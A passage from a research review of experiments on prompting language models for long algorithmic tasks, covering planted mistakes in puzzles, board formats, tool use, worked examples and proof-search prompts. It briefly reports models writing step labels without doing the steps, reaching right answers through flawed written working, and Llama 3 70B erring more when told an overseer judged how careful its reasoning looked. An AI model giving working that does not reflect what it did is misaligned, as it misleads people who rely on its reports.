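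Look-back had a smaller effect, though its size is unclear. In their introduction, Panda and colleagues report a loss of 23.85 percentage points as look-back rises from one to seven. Their detailed results, which cover replies with visible working, show a fall from 32.4% to 22.1%, or about 10 points. The larger figure may be a relative loss, since they also present the effect as a percentage of each model's starting score.

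### How the procedures went wrong

Panda and colleagues also checked the intermediate values that the models wrote. They counted a step as correct if it followed from the model's own earlier values, so one early mistake did not make every later step wrong. Four measures changed with length:

| Measure | 5 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 63% | 20% |
| Share of the procedure completed before the first error | 89% | 28% |
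| First errors that involved a wrong value, swapped values or a skipped step | 23% | 36% |
| Wrong results with no readable answer at all | 29% | 43% |

The second and third rows cover the ten models that usually showed their steps.

Arithmetic slips were the most common first error at every look-back, though some were only rounding errors. Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, completed 52% of a procedure on average before its first error when the researchers allowed a difference of 0.1%, and 85% when they allowed 1%.

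**Lost values** became more common as procedures grew. In a typical case, the model uses S4 where the step calls for S5. These errors made up 15% of first errors with a look-back of one and 22% to 26% with longer look-backs.

Skipped steps also increased, with many models writing out fewer steps than the procedure contained. The count relies on labels such as "Step 12", which some replies copied without doing the calculations. Only 37% of replies with the right number of labels had every step correct.

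Early answers are harder to interpret. On the sample problem above, Mistral 7B answered 12, then worked through the steps to the correct value of 8, but gave 12 again. However, gpt-oss-120b often answered with no visible steps and had the highest average accuracy, 60%. Other models wrote all their steps, answered, and then added long, unnecessary text, which made their answers look early. Models almost never corrected a wrong early answer later in the same reply.

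The prompt may have caused some of these failures. Panda and colleagues instructed the model to show all intermediate steps, but also that the output "must contain only the tagged answer", and their example of a correct reply had no steps. They acknowledge the ambiguity and say they intended the steps to come first. A model that gave only the answer would lose the benefit of written working, and the loss would probably grow with the length of the procedure. Because the prompt was the same at every length, separating the effect of the ambiguity from the effect of length would require another run with a clearer prompt.

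These scores also don't show the upper limit for current models, because the study left out commercial frontier models. The large open model DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 97% of 2,000 easier problems, which had 5 to 95 steps, a look-back of one and starting values between 0 and 1.

### What a description can repair

An algorithm description helps most when it contains something the model needs but lacks. The arithmetic procedures are an extreme case because the listed steps define the problem. A description can also make a model stick to one method, as the digit-by-digit procedure did for addition in Raju and Netrapalli's experiments.

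Giving the model the full procedure may also replace a method with one that is easier to carry out. The recursive solution to Tower of Hanoi requires the solver to remember a series of unfinished smaller puzzles, while the clockwise rule requires only the current position and the last move. The same model's accuracy could differ considerably between the two methods, but none of these studies compared them.

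Even with a full description of the procedure, a model can multiply wrongly, pick up the wrong value or end its answer too soon. Such failures probably explain why giving the model a rule for every move did not prevent the decline in Raju and Netrapalli's Tower of Hanoi test. They gave the disks random labels so that a memorised list of moves would be wrong.

Asking the model to write a program for the task is an easy way to check whether describing the procedure is likely to help. If the program works on small inputs, the model already has the method, and describing it in the prompt will probably add little. Where the task allows it, running the program also avoids a long chain of written steps.

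## Experiments that add advice, examples or required working to puzzles

A prompt can include a short rule that gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi. Most grid puzzles have no such rule. The solver knows the conditions a finished grid must meet, makes the forced moves, and sometimes has to guess and go back. A prompt can't give this whole method in a few lines, but it can include advice, solved puzzles or an instruction to show working.

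### Six grid puzzles and four planted mistakes

Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026), in *TopoBench*, tested nine models on six families of puzzle, with 50 puzzles per family at each of three difficulty levels:

- Flow Free: join matching letters with paths that fill the grid and never cross.
- Bridges: connect numbered islands.
- Loopy: draw a single closed loop that fits the clues.
- Galaxies: divide the grid into regions that look the same after half a turn.
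- Undead: place monsters so that the number visible from each edge, sometimes through mirrors, matches the clues.
- Pattern: fill in cells to match the run lengths given for each row and column.

Harder levels have bigger boards and mostly need longer chains of deduction. The best model, GPT-5 mini at high reasoning effort, solved 71% of the easy puzzles, 44% of the medium ones and 24% of the hard ones.

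The researchers studied Bridges most closely. Each island must have as many bridges as its number, with at most two between any pair, no crossings, and every island connected to the rest. Some moves are forced. For example, an island marked 4 in a corner has at most two neighbours, so it needs two bridges to each. When no move is forced, the solver has to try a bridge and see whether it leads to a contradiction.

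To find out why models failed, the researchers had GPT-5 mini label the mistakes in 750 reasoning traces from DeepSeek V3.2, an open reasoning model. Among the 455 traces that ended in failure, 33% repeated a line of play, 32% committed early to a wrong position and kept building on it, and only 4% made a move that broke a rule. These counts don't separate mistakes that cause failure from those a model makes once it is already stuck. To test which mistakes cause failure, the researchers gave DeepSeek V3.2 about the first 15% of a correct solution, altered to include mistakes, and had it finish the puzzle.

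| Planted mistake | Bridges solved | Undead solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.7% |
| A wrong path from the first move | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| One move that breaks a rule | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Recent boards that don't match the moves | 58.4% | 33.0% |
| Two wrong attempts, each undone | 62.2% | 39.0% |

Committing early to a wrong path lowered accuracy the most on Bridges. It made no difference on easy boards, but accuracy fell from 82% to 43% on medium boards and from 32% to 8% on hard ones. Losing the correct opening moves doesn't explain the drop, because the model did at least as well when it started from an empty board (74%, on a different sample of puzzles). The comparison with the other mistakes is less fair, because the wrong path replaced the whole opening while the rule-breaking move changed only its last step. On Undead, three of the mistakes lowered accuracy by about the same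 amount.

Revisiting failed attempts was one of the most common behaviors in failed traces, but deliberately inserting it made no significant difference. Breaking a rule was rare but hurt performance. The model seems to have treated the illegal position as valid and continued from it.

### Ten prompts for Bridges

If a model fails because it commits too early, the obvious remedy is to tell it to plan, backtrack or check its work. Maniparambil and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek V3.2 on 50 medium and 50 hard Bridges puzzles per prompt. The percentages solved were:

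| Addition to the prompt | Medium | Hard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| One sentence telling the model to backtrack from dead ends | 84 | 28 | 56 |
| Advice to make forced moves first and guess last | 78 | 30 | 54 |
| Advice to check the finished board and fix it | 78 | 24 | 51 |
| One solved puzzle, moves and boards only | 76 | 42 | 59 |
| One solved puzzle with written reasoning | 86 | 28 | 57 |
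| Two solved puzzles with written reasoning | 76 | 30 | 53 |
| One solved puzzle that starts with a plan | 74 | 30 | 52 |
| A mistake and its repair, concise | 86 | 36 | 61 |
| A mistake and its repair, with written reasoning | 80 | 30 | 55 |

The best addition beat the baseline by one point. On hard puzzles, the three pieces of advice cut accuracy from 40% to between 24% and 30%. The researchers concluded that the model ignores abstract advice, and that longer prompts do worse on hard puzzles because they leave less space for the model's reasoning.

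The evidence for harm is inconclusive. With 50 puzzles per cell, the fall from 40% to 30% has a margin of error of about 19 points, and the fall from 40% to 24% has one of about 18, so neither rules out a true effect of zero. A puzzle-by-puzzle comparison could narrow these margins, but the published totals don't allow one.

Eight of the nine additions scored below the baseline on hard puzzles, but this could be due to chance because all nine were compared with the same baseline run. If the model happened to do well on those 50 puzzles in that run, every addition would look harmful. The additions averaged 31% on hard puzzles, 9 points below the baseline, with a margin of error of about 14 points that comes almost entirely from the single baseline run. On medium puzzles, what appears to be the same baseline prompt scored 88% in the main benchmark and 80% here, which gives an idea of how much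 runs can vary. The nine additions averaged 80% on medium puzzles, the same as the baseline here.

There is better evidence that the additions did not help. Over all the puzzles, they averaged 55%, against 60% for the baseline. The margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, so the average addition probably did not help by more than about 5 points.

The baseline prompt already contained the full rules, a solved example without steps and the words "Think step by step", and DeepSeek V3.2 was running in its reasoning mode. This left little for strategic advice and more detailed examples to supply. The experiment tested whether they add anything for a reasoning model that has already been asked to reason. It did not test the effect of requesting an explanation, because every prompt included that request.

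### Changing how the board is written

Other changes, such as rewriting the grid, helped much more on the same puzzles. Tokenizers often merge neighbouring characters, so two rows with the same number of cells can take up different numbers of tokens, and the model has to work out which cells lie above one another. Maniparambil and colleagues rewrote each board as integers separated by commas, which gave every row the same number of tokens. On hard Bridges puzzles, accuracy rose from 22% to 86% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 40% to 74% for DeepSeek V3.2, and from 44% to 54% for GPT-5 mini. Only the GPT-5 mini gain could easily be due to chance.

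The integer format did not always help. Averaged over all difficulty levels, DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 44% to 18% on Undead, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 75% to 53% on Pattern. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on each model's tokeniser and the formats in its training data.

They also gave DeepSeek V3.2 tools that kept track of the board. One tool made a move and rejected it if it was illegal, and another redrew the board as text. A third listed how many bridges each island still needed. On 50 hard puzzles, the results were:

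| Tools | Solved | Answers with a valid board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% |
| Make a move, redraw the board | 26% | 96% |
| Make a move, redraw the board, list remaining bridges | 42% | 100% |
| Make a move, list remaining bridges | 46% | 100% |
| Full set, which also lists legal moves and connected groups | 50% | 100% |

Adding a list of the remaining bridges raised accuracy by 16 points over the tools that only made moves and redrew the board. Those two tools alone had lowered accuracy below the level without tools, so most of the gain recovered that loss. The redrawn board contains the same information as the list, but to extract it the model would have to look in four directions from every island and count the bridges. With only the two tools, the model redrew the board an average of 12.5 times per puzzle.

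The margins of error that weaken the evidence of harm from advice also apply here. With 50 puzzles per cell, a 16-point gain has a margin of about 18 points, and the 10-point gain from the full set of tools over no tools has a margin of about 19, so either gain could be due to chance. The increase in valid boards is far too large to be chance, though it comes partly from having a tool that rejects illegal moves.

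Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to extract constraints from a drawing made of text, but reason well enough once they have them. The integer format is the best evidence for this on Bridges. It also shows that a longer prompt need not lower accuracy, since integer boards use more tokens than plain boards.

Newer models do much better on some text grids. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 very hard Sudoku puzzles and none of 200 large mazes in April 2026. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved 68% of 50 Sudokus from the same test set, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54%. Each solved 26% of 50 mazes. Both still made errors laying out the grid, and 16 to 18 of each model's 50 maze answers were malformed, almost always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30.

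### Required working on tasks with up to 50 steps

Advice might do more on tasks where every step is fixed and the model only has to keep track of the current state. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 6,000 trials on three such tasks, each with 5 to 50 steps. One task rotates and shifts a 3 × 3 grid of numbers. Another updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. In the third, ten agents form alliances and rivalries one at a time, and the model must work out every relationship that follows from each new one.

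The study tested five chat models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but no reasoning models. Claude 3.7 scored highest overall. Averaged over all lengths, it solved 71% of the variable problems, 18% of the grid problems and 6% of the alliance problems. Fitting the p^N formula to its scores gave a 50% horizon of about 53 steps for the variable problems and under 5 for the alliance problems. In the alliance task, one missed relationship quickly makes others wrong.

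The researchers suspected that the prompt might have caused the poor alliance scores, so they tested Claude 3.7 on 20 problems of 15 steps each, with and without an instruction to restate all the agents' beliefs after every operation. The model solved none of them either way.

This is weak evidence that required working cannot help. A model with a true accuracy of 14% would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time, so the test could easily have missed a modest gain. The test was also limited by a floor effect and would have been more informative at 5 steps, where Claude 3.7 solved 35% of the problems.

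More importantly, the instruction barely changed what the model wrote. Replies averaged about 1,280 tokens without it and 1,360 with it. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so restating every pair after each of 15 operations would take 675 statements, which would not fit in 80 extra tokens. Claude 3.7 was evidently already writing out steps and did not add the full restatement. The published baseline prompts for the grid and variable tasks also asked for a line of working per step.

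Three other variants, again with 20 alliance problems at 15 steps, gave:

| Variant | Solved |
|---|---|
| A: a strict output format | 0% |
| B: numbered slots marking each agent's position | 20% |
| C: an explicit statement of how alliances and rivalries spread | 0% |

Variant C supplied part of the method and didn't help. The model solved four of 20 problems with variant B and none of the 20 in the comparison set, a difference that could be chance (p ≈ 0.11). But the result fits with others in which clearer labels helped, such as the integer boards in Bridges and the labelled digits in Raju and Netrapalli's multiplication prompt. Chapra and colleagues have no explanation for the result and did not test variant B at other lengths or on other models.

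Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, gave 18 models a similar task, keeping track of three people's points over three to seven updates. The baseline prompt told the models to reply with only the final number, and replies were cut off after 16 tokens. Accuracy was 31.7%. Telling the models to think step by step, with a limit of 512 tokens, raised it to 88.0%, and twelve of them then solved all 60 problems. Most of the gain came from the new instruction, not the higher limit. Part of the gain may reflect the scoring rather than better tracking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 60 correct, but the 16-token limit had cut off every one of its replies on the longer problems.

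### Correct answers with wrong working

Chapra and colleagues also compared each model's written steps with the true ones. Overall, 14.5% of the correct answers (about 123 of 850, going by the published rates) followed working that contained an error. For Claude 3.7, the share was 8% on the variables, 21% on the grid and 56% on the alliances, where it gave only 25 correct answers.

The researchers call these answers lucky guesses. That is plausible for the alliance task, which asks about a single pair of agents, so a guess has a fair chance of being right. They checked 20 such cases by hand and found no valid alternative reasoning. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the other two tasks, where the model must report a whole grid or all seven variables. A model that carried a wrong grid forward would almost never end up with the right one. More likely, the model wrote down a step incorrectly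 but did not build on the mistake, or corrected it later without writing down the correction.

A similar share of newer models' correct solutions contain mistakes, but few of the mistakes matter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In 8 of these, the model dropped or repaired the line of thought containing the mistake. In 7, the mistake was in a side remark, and in another 7 it was a slip in arithmetic or algebra that did not affect the conclusion. Only 2 solutions had no valid argument for their answer.

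*GRACE* (2026) is a benchmark that checks whether each reasoning step follows from a supplied text. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. Sometimes the model used a fact it remembered from training instead of the text, and sometimes it noticed its mistake and changed course.

A requested explanation is therefore imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, since a model can give the right answer despite a wrong step. Other models may not find these errors reliably. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors without knowing the answers. On average, they flagged about half of the 24 correct solutions that contained a false step, but also about a third of the solutions without one. For procedural tasks, a program can check every step instead, as in Chapra and colleagues' study.

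### Does added text crowd out reasoning?

Maniparambil and colleagues' suggestion that extra prompt text leaves less space for reasoning is unlikely to be literally true. They allowed 100,000 tokens per puzzle, and DeepSeek V3.2 used about 26,000 on average on hard Bridges puzzles without tools. Their longest single example was about 140 lines.

Added text could still change how long a model chooses to reason. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, tested this on five reasoning models with 400 mathematics olympiad problems. They gave each model every problem on its own, and again after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, which the prompt labelled as old data. The models reasoned less after the plays and got fewer answers right:

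| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after the plays | Change in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |

The models that cut their reasoning most generally lost the most accuracy. But on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Gemini 3 Flash Preview reasoned 74% less when the question followed an unrelated one in the same conversation, and lost only about a point of accuracy. The researchers also ran two of the models 50 times on each of 30 olympiad problems, and accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones. The easy problems probably needed less reasoning than the models usually gave them.

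Most of the lost reasoning was checking done after the model had a first answer. When the plays came before an easier set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner but wrote 36% less after that point. The researchers then removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of the plays came first. The earlier reasoning was identical, so the prompt caused the difference.

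The Bridges results resemble this in some ways, since DeepSeek V3.2 is a reasoning model and any losses were on hard puzzles. Small additions can also shorten reasoning. A few hundred tokens of irrelevant text cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%. On-topic text can do this too. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare's plays with mathematical lemmas and proofs, two models reasoned slightly less than they had with the plays and scored about the same. The researchers did not choose the lemmas to help with the problems, so a good worked example could have a different effect.

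Other evidence counts against the explanation. In *Reasoning Shift*, reasoning got shorter as the added text got longer. On hard Bridges puzzles, accuracy was 28% with a single sentence about backtracking and 36% with a recovery example of about 100 lines. In the planted-mistake experiments, a control that lengthened the prompt by repeating correct moves changed accuracy by about one point on Bridges and less than one on Undead. A second control, which used random material, lowered accuracy on Undead by 9 points, so the effect may depend on what the extra text contains.

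Shorter reasoning isn't always worse. With the full set of tools, DeepSeek V3.2 used about a third fewer tokens than with no tools and solved at least as many puzzles. Restoring the length of the reasoning also doesn't fully restore accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with irrelevant text, after which its reasoning stayed nearly as long with 32,000 tokens of the plays as without them. Adding the plays still lowered its accuracy from 96.1% to 93.8%, compared with a drop from 94.5% to 91.4% before the training.

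Asking for more effort didn't solve the problem. A prompt that demanded "absolute maximum" effort and a written account of every step and rejected idea made gpt-oss-120b's reasoning about 14% longer both with and without the plays, so the plays still halved its length. The model's accuracy after the plays was 61.8%, no better than with the ordinary prompt. The prompt raised the accuracy of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 after the plays by 3 to 4 points, which is within the margin of error.

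The crowding hypothesis is therefore plausible for long additions to a reasoning model's prompt, but the Bridges experiment can't confirm it. The published results of the prompt test don't include the length of the model's reasoning, and it isn't certain that accuracy fell. A better test would use more puzzles, record reasoning tokens for each prompt and compare the advice with neutral text of the same length.

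## Experiments in which the prompt change raised accuracy

Extra examples and advice did little in most of the matching and puzzle experiments, where the baseline prompt already let the model reason at length and the model already knew a suitable method. In other experiments, prompt changes raised accuracy by 50 points or more, usually because the baseline prompt limited the model or because the new prompt supplied a procedure the model was not using.

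### Steps that the default prompt discouraged

The default prompt on the data structure benchmark DSR-Bench discouraged written steps and required the answer in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. He and colleagues ran 13 models on the benchmark and compared the default with four other prompts on five of them, all chat models. One prompt added a field for steps to the JSON, and another added "Let's think step by step". A third gave one worked example with steps, and the fourth gave three examples without steps. All four dropped the default's sentence "No additional text needed".

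Averaging the 30 tasks in the paper's appendix gives these percentages:

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 58 | 48 | 67 | 55 |
| Field for steps | 85 | 58 | 73 | 69 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 97 | 60 | 73 | 70 |
| One worked example with steps | 83 | 59 | 72 | 70 |
| Three worked examples without steps | 83 | 60 | 71 | 67 |

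In the paper's 2025 preprint, the fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 34% with the default prompt and 46% to 48% with the other prompts.

The gains were largest on tasks that need careful bookkeeping. On hashmap tasks, adding "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 19% to 99% and DeepSeek-V3's from 4% to 100%. On simple array operations, both models were already at or near 100%. The default prompt had kept these models from using a skill they already had, so asking for steps mostly restored lost accuracy.

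Examples without steps helped almost as much as a request for steps. This is surprising because Ariel and colleagues found that models copy the short form of such examples. The models may have written out steps once the sentence "No additional text needed" was gone, or the examples may have made the answer format clearer. A prompt that only deleted that sentence would distinguish between these explanations, but it was not among the five prompts.

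The format of the steps also affected accuracy. On Bloom filters, which use a row of counters to record the items in a set, GPT-4.1 scored 36% with the field for steps and 91% with "Let's think step by step". Similarly, accuracy fell when He and colleagues used JSON for the reasoning in a worked example for hashmaps, and recovered when they rewrote the reasoning in ordinary language.

When GPT-4.1 had to reply with only a Python function, its functions solved every hashmap problem. When it had to write code and then work out the output itself, it scored 9%, lower than with the default prompt.

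### Whether the gain lasts on longer inputs

The prompt comparison appears to cover only the shortest problems, with 5 to 10 items or operations, since its default scores match the paper's scores for that length. GPT-4.1 scored much lower on longer queue problems, which left more room for improvement.

Another experiment in the paper gives indirect evidence about longer inputs. For their comparison of formal and story problems, He and colleagues used the ice cream queue, a clinic that stores appointments in a search tree, and a pilot who visits planets in the order set by a graph algorithm. GPT-4.1 had the field for steps. The percentages solved were:

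| Task | GPT-4.1, formal | GPT-4.1, story | o4-mini, formal | o4-mini, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 100 | 77 | 100 | 83 |
| Search tree | 88 | 59 | 100 | 93 |
| Graph | 42 | 43 | 84 | 67 |

o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, scored 100%, 88% and 64% at the three lengths. The average of these scores equals its 84% in this experiment, so the experiment probably pooled all three lengths. If so, GPT-4.1 with a field for steps solved every queue problem, even those with 21 to 30 operations, where it had scored 19% with the default prompt.

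As problems got longer, the gain seems to have held fully on queues but shrunk sharply on graphs, where the model has to track which nodes it has visited and which it still has to return to. With the field for steps, GPT-4.1 scored 86% on short graph problems but 42% overall, which implies an average of only about 20% at the two longer lengths. Its default scores at those lengths were 5% and 0%.

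Even with room to write out steps, GPT-4.1 scored 23 points lower on the queue task and 29 points lower on the search tree task when it had to extract the operations from a story. Its graph score didn't change, perhaps because it was already failing at the traversal itself.

He and colleagues did not test the prompt styles on reasoning models, but they did remove one brevity instruction, "Answer the question in 8000 tokens", from GPT-5's prompt for priority queues, in which each item has a rank. GPT-5 solved 84%, 44% and 28% of the problems at the three lengths with the instruction, and 87%, 43% and 23% without it. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 does its working before it replies, so the reply contained little working for the instruction to cut.

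Not all reasoning models scored well. Phi-4-reasoning, which has 14 billion parameters, solved 33% of the short queue problems, 2% of the medium ones and none of the long ones.

### A worked example for an unfamiliar task

He and colleagues found that a worked example with steps helped most on less familiar data structures, such as the suffix tree, which stores every ending of a word so that endings with the same first letters share a branch. The word "aba", with a dollar sign marking its end, has the endings "aba$", "ba$", "a$" and "$". Two of them begin with "a", so they share a branch labelled "a" that then splits into "$" and "ba$". The answer lists the labels in a set order: $, a, $, ba$, ba$. Models had to do this for longer words:

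| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| Field for steps | 49 | 29 | 19 | 13 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 87 | 24 | 18 | 11 |
| One worked example with steps | 69 | 56 | 39 | 22 |
| Three worked examples without steps | 28 | 27 | 19 | 18 |

The worked example roughly doubled the accuracy of Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini compared with "Let's think step by step". Examples that gave only answers did not, so the improvement probably came from the demonstrated method. In He and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 scored 87% with only the request for steps, which contradicts their statement that every model scored below 40% without examples. The worked example did not raise GPT-4.1's accuracy and may have lowered it.

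With about 30 problems per task, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between two prompts is around 20 points. Only Claude's gain is clearly larger than that, though accuracy rose in all three cases.

The same kind of example did badly on red-black trees, which are search trees that recolour and rearrange their nodes to stay balanced. On a series of insertions and deletions, the scores were:

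| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 31 | 44 | 30 | 43 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 96 | 60 | 67 | 44 |
| One worked example with steps | 37 | 3 | 12 | 28 |

Three of the four models did worse with the example than with the default prompt, which discouraged steps. This may be because the rebalancing rules have several cases and a single short example can show only a few of them, so a model that imitates the example closely may apply the wrong case.

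### Addition with every step spelled out

In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022), Zhou, Nova and colleagues tested how much detail a worked example needs by having Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, add whole numbers. They argued that ordinary examples leave the rule ambiguous. In 182 + 376, for instance, 2 + 6 produces no carry and 8 + 7 produces a carry of 1, so a model could conclude that sums above 9 carry, or that the second pair of digits always does.

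Their solution, which they called algorithmic prompting, was to write out every calculation in the example and state the reason for it. An illustrative line in this style, not taken from their prompt, would be:

> Last digits 8 and 7, carry 0. 8 + 7 + 0 = 15. 15 is greater than 9, so write 5 and carry 1. Digits left: 1 and 3.

Zhou and colleagues gave a model a prompt containing three worked additions with answers of up to five digits, then tested it on 2,000 problems with answers of up to 19 digits. The model was nearly perfect at every length. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew when the prompt instead contained examples with only answers, examples with ordinary reasoning, or instructions without examples.

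The gain persisted at the largest size in the experiment. The experiment went no further because the detailed steps take up so much text that the model's 8,000-token context began to run out at 19 digits. Models that followed Raju and Netrapalli's similar procedure did eventually fail on longer numbers.

Small details in the worked examples had a large effect on accuracy. It dropped when the researchers left out the equation that produces the carry, and when the model had to find the right digit by its position. In the final version, the model at each step copied the digits it had not yet processed and always took the last one, which is much easier than counting to the seventh digit of a long number. Accuracy was extremely low when the examples listed intermediate values without explaining them.

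The researchers also checked that the model was following the procedure. Whenever its final answer was right, every intermediate step was right too. When they put an error in every calculation in the examples, accuracy fell to almost zero, so the model was copying the method, not just the layout.

The algorithmic prompt for multiplication used products of a one-digit number and a number of up to three digits as building blocks, because Codex could already compute them. This took fewer steps than breaking the work down to single digits and avoided steps the model did badly. Compared with the best alternative prompts, algorithmic prompting cut errors on long problems by a factor of about 5 for multiplication, 9 for addition and 2 for subtraction. On parity, which asks whether a list contains an odd number of 1s, it cut them by a factor of about 10.

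When Zhou and colleagues used the detailed procedure in word problems, it helped the model with difficult calculations but weakened its general reasoning, an effect they call interference.

With the baseline prompt, the model in these experiments had no clear, reliable method for long addition. In the stable matching tests, by contrast, models already knew the algorithm, so a trace of a small market taught them little. Zhou and colleagues also gave the model an easier way to carry out each step, which can help even a model that already knows the method.

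### Telling a model to look for a proof

A model may know two methods and choose the wrong one. Sourav and Balwani (2026) studied this in *The Tell-Tale Trace* using Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. One such assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable. Proving that it is unsatisfiable requires ruling out every assignment, usually by splitting the problem into cases.

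A formula that requires (A or B), (A or not B), (not A or B), and (not A or not B) all to hold is unsatisfiable. If A is true, (not A or B) requires B to be true, but (not A or not B) requires B to be false. If A is false, (A or B) requires B to be true, but (A or not B) requires B to be false.

Llama 3 70B often skipped this kind of argument. At difficulty levels where it solved some satisfiable formulas and missed others, it got 53% of the satisfiable formulas right but only 16% of the unsatisfiable ones. In 80% of its completed answers on unsatisfiable formulas, it answered that a solution existed. In these answers, it typically proposed some values and checked them, and it searched less for contradictions than in its correct answers.

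The baseline prompt already told the model to work carefully, reason step by step, and explain why no solution exists if that was its answer. Sourav and Balwani then tried two follow-up prompts. A plain retry told the model that its previous answer might be wrong and asked it to start again. The proof-search prompt told it to choose a variable, split into cases, follow the consequences of each, and look for a condition that could not be met.

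The published percentages fit a set of 60 unsatisfiable formulas, of which the model had got 8 right and 52 wrong:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.3% | |
| Plain retry | 10.0% | 6 of 52 |
| Proof search | 85.0% | 44 of 52 |

With the plain retry, the model gave 6 correct answers out of 60 (10%), all of them corrections of earlier mistakes. It must therefore have given wrong answers to all 8 formulas it had originally solved. This fits a strong tendency to answer "satisfiable" that another attempt doesn't change.

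The 75-point difference between the two prompts is weaker evidence for the procedure than it appears, because the proof-search prompt also hinted at the answer. It told the model that the formula "may be UNSAT" and that it should try to prove so. Every formula was unsatisfiable, so a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would have scored 100%. The scoring checked only the final label, not whether the proof was valid. Running the same prompt on satisfiable formulas would show how often it leads the model to label them unsatisfiable.

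The model's reasoning changed as intended. The share of sentences in which it searched for contradictions rose from 6.6% to 11.0%, while the share in which it moved towards a "satisfiable" answer fell from 2.6% to 1.1%. But the proof-search prompt was longer and more detailed than the retry, and Sourav and Balwani acknowledge that this could account for some of the gain. They did not report results by difficulty, so it isn't clear whether the gain extended to the hardest formulas.

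Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B did not need this help, since they solved nearly all the unsatisfiable formulas with the ordinary prompts. Llama 3 70B made more false claims of satisfiability when the prompt, instead of naming a method, told it to appear attentive and methodical or said that an overseer was checking whether its reasoning looked careful.

The proof-search prompt may have worked better than the general advice given for Bridges puzzles because it named an operation that the model's answers mostly lacked. DeepSeek V3.2 was already trying moves and undoing them on Bridges, so telling it to backtrack helped little.

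### N-Queens and repeated checking

In the N-Queens puzzle, the solver places N queens on an N × N chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, compared a baseline prompt with a structured prompt meant to make models reason about these constraints. Seven open models with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters attempted boards from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12. With the structured prompt, average accuracy rose from 37.4% to 90.0% over 2,800 trials, and replies took 1.56 times as long.

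N-Queens suits a prompt that encourages checking because a finished board is easy to test. Two queens share a diagonal if they are as many rows apart as columns. Twelve queens form 66 pairs, so a model can write out every check in a short reply and then repair the board. Models already know the rules, so the structured prompt probably helped them apply the rules consistently.

Xu and colleagues emphasise that smaller models benefited more, with relative gains of 244.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 66.8% for the 120-billion one. Much of this difference may come from the models' baselines. The small model's score rose to about 3.4 times its baseline, which therefore cannot have been above 29%. The large model's baseline could have been as high as 60%, which would leave at most 40 points to gain. The averages also combine easy and hard boards, so they don't show whether the gain was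 as large on 12 × 12 boards as on 4 × 4 ones.

The paper's most striking result comes from a larger system, also called PRIME, not just a prompt. One agent carries out the steps, another checks them against the constraints, and a third decides when to go back. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Average accuracy across 86 algorithmic tasks rose from 26.8% to 93.8%. On simulating a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, it rose from 8.9% to 92.4%.

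Xu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to repeated checking. This is consistent with the million-move Tower of Hanoi run, where voting caught errors before they affected later moves. But the system uses several model calls and extra training, so its results do not show how much a single prompt could achieve on these tasks.

### Questions about long tool outputs

The effect of a request for reasoning can also depend on the question, even when the input stays the same. Language models often call outside software, such as a hotel booking service, and receive long JSON records in return. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about such records. The questions came in three types:

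- Look-up questions ask for one value, such as the price of a particular room.
- Filtering questions ask for every record that meets a condition, such as all rooms under $200.
- Aggregation questions combine records, for example by finding the average price.

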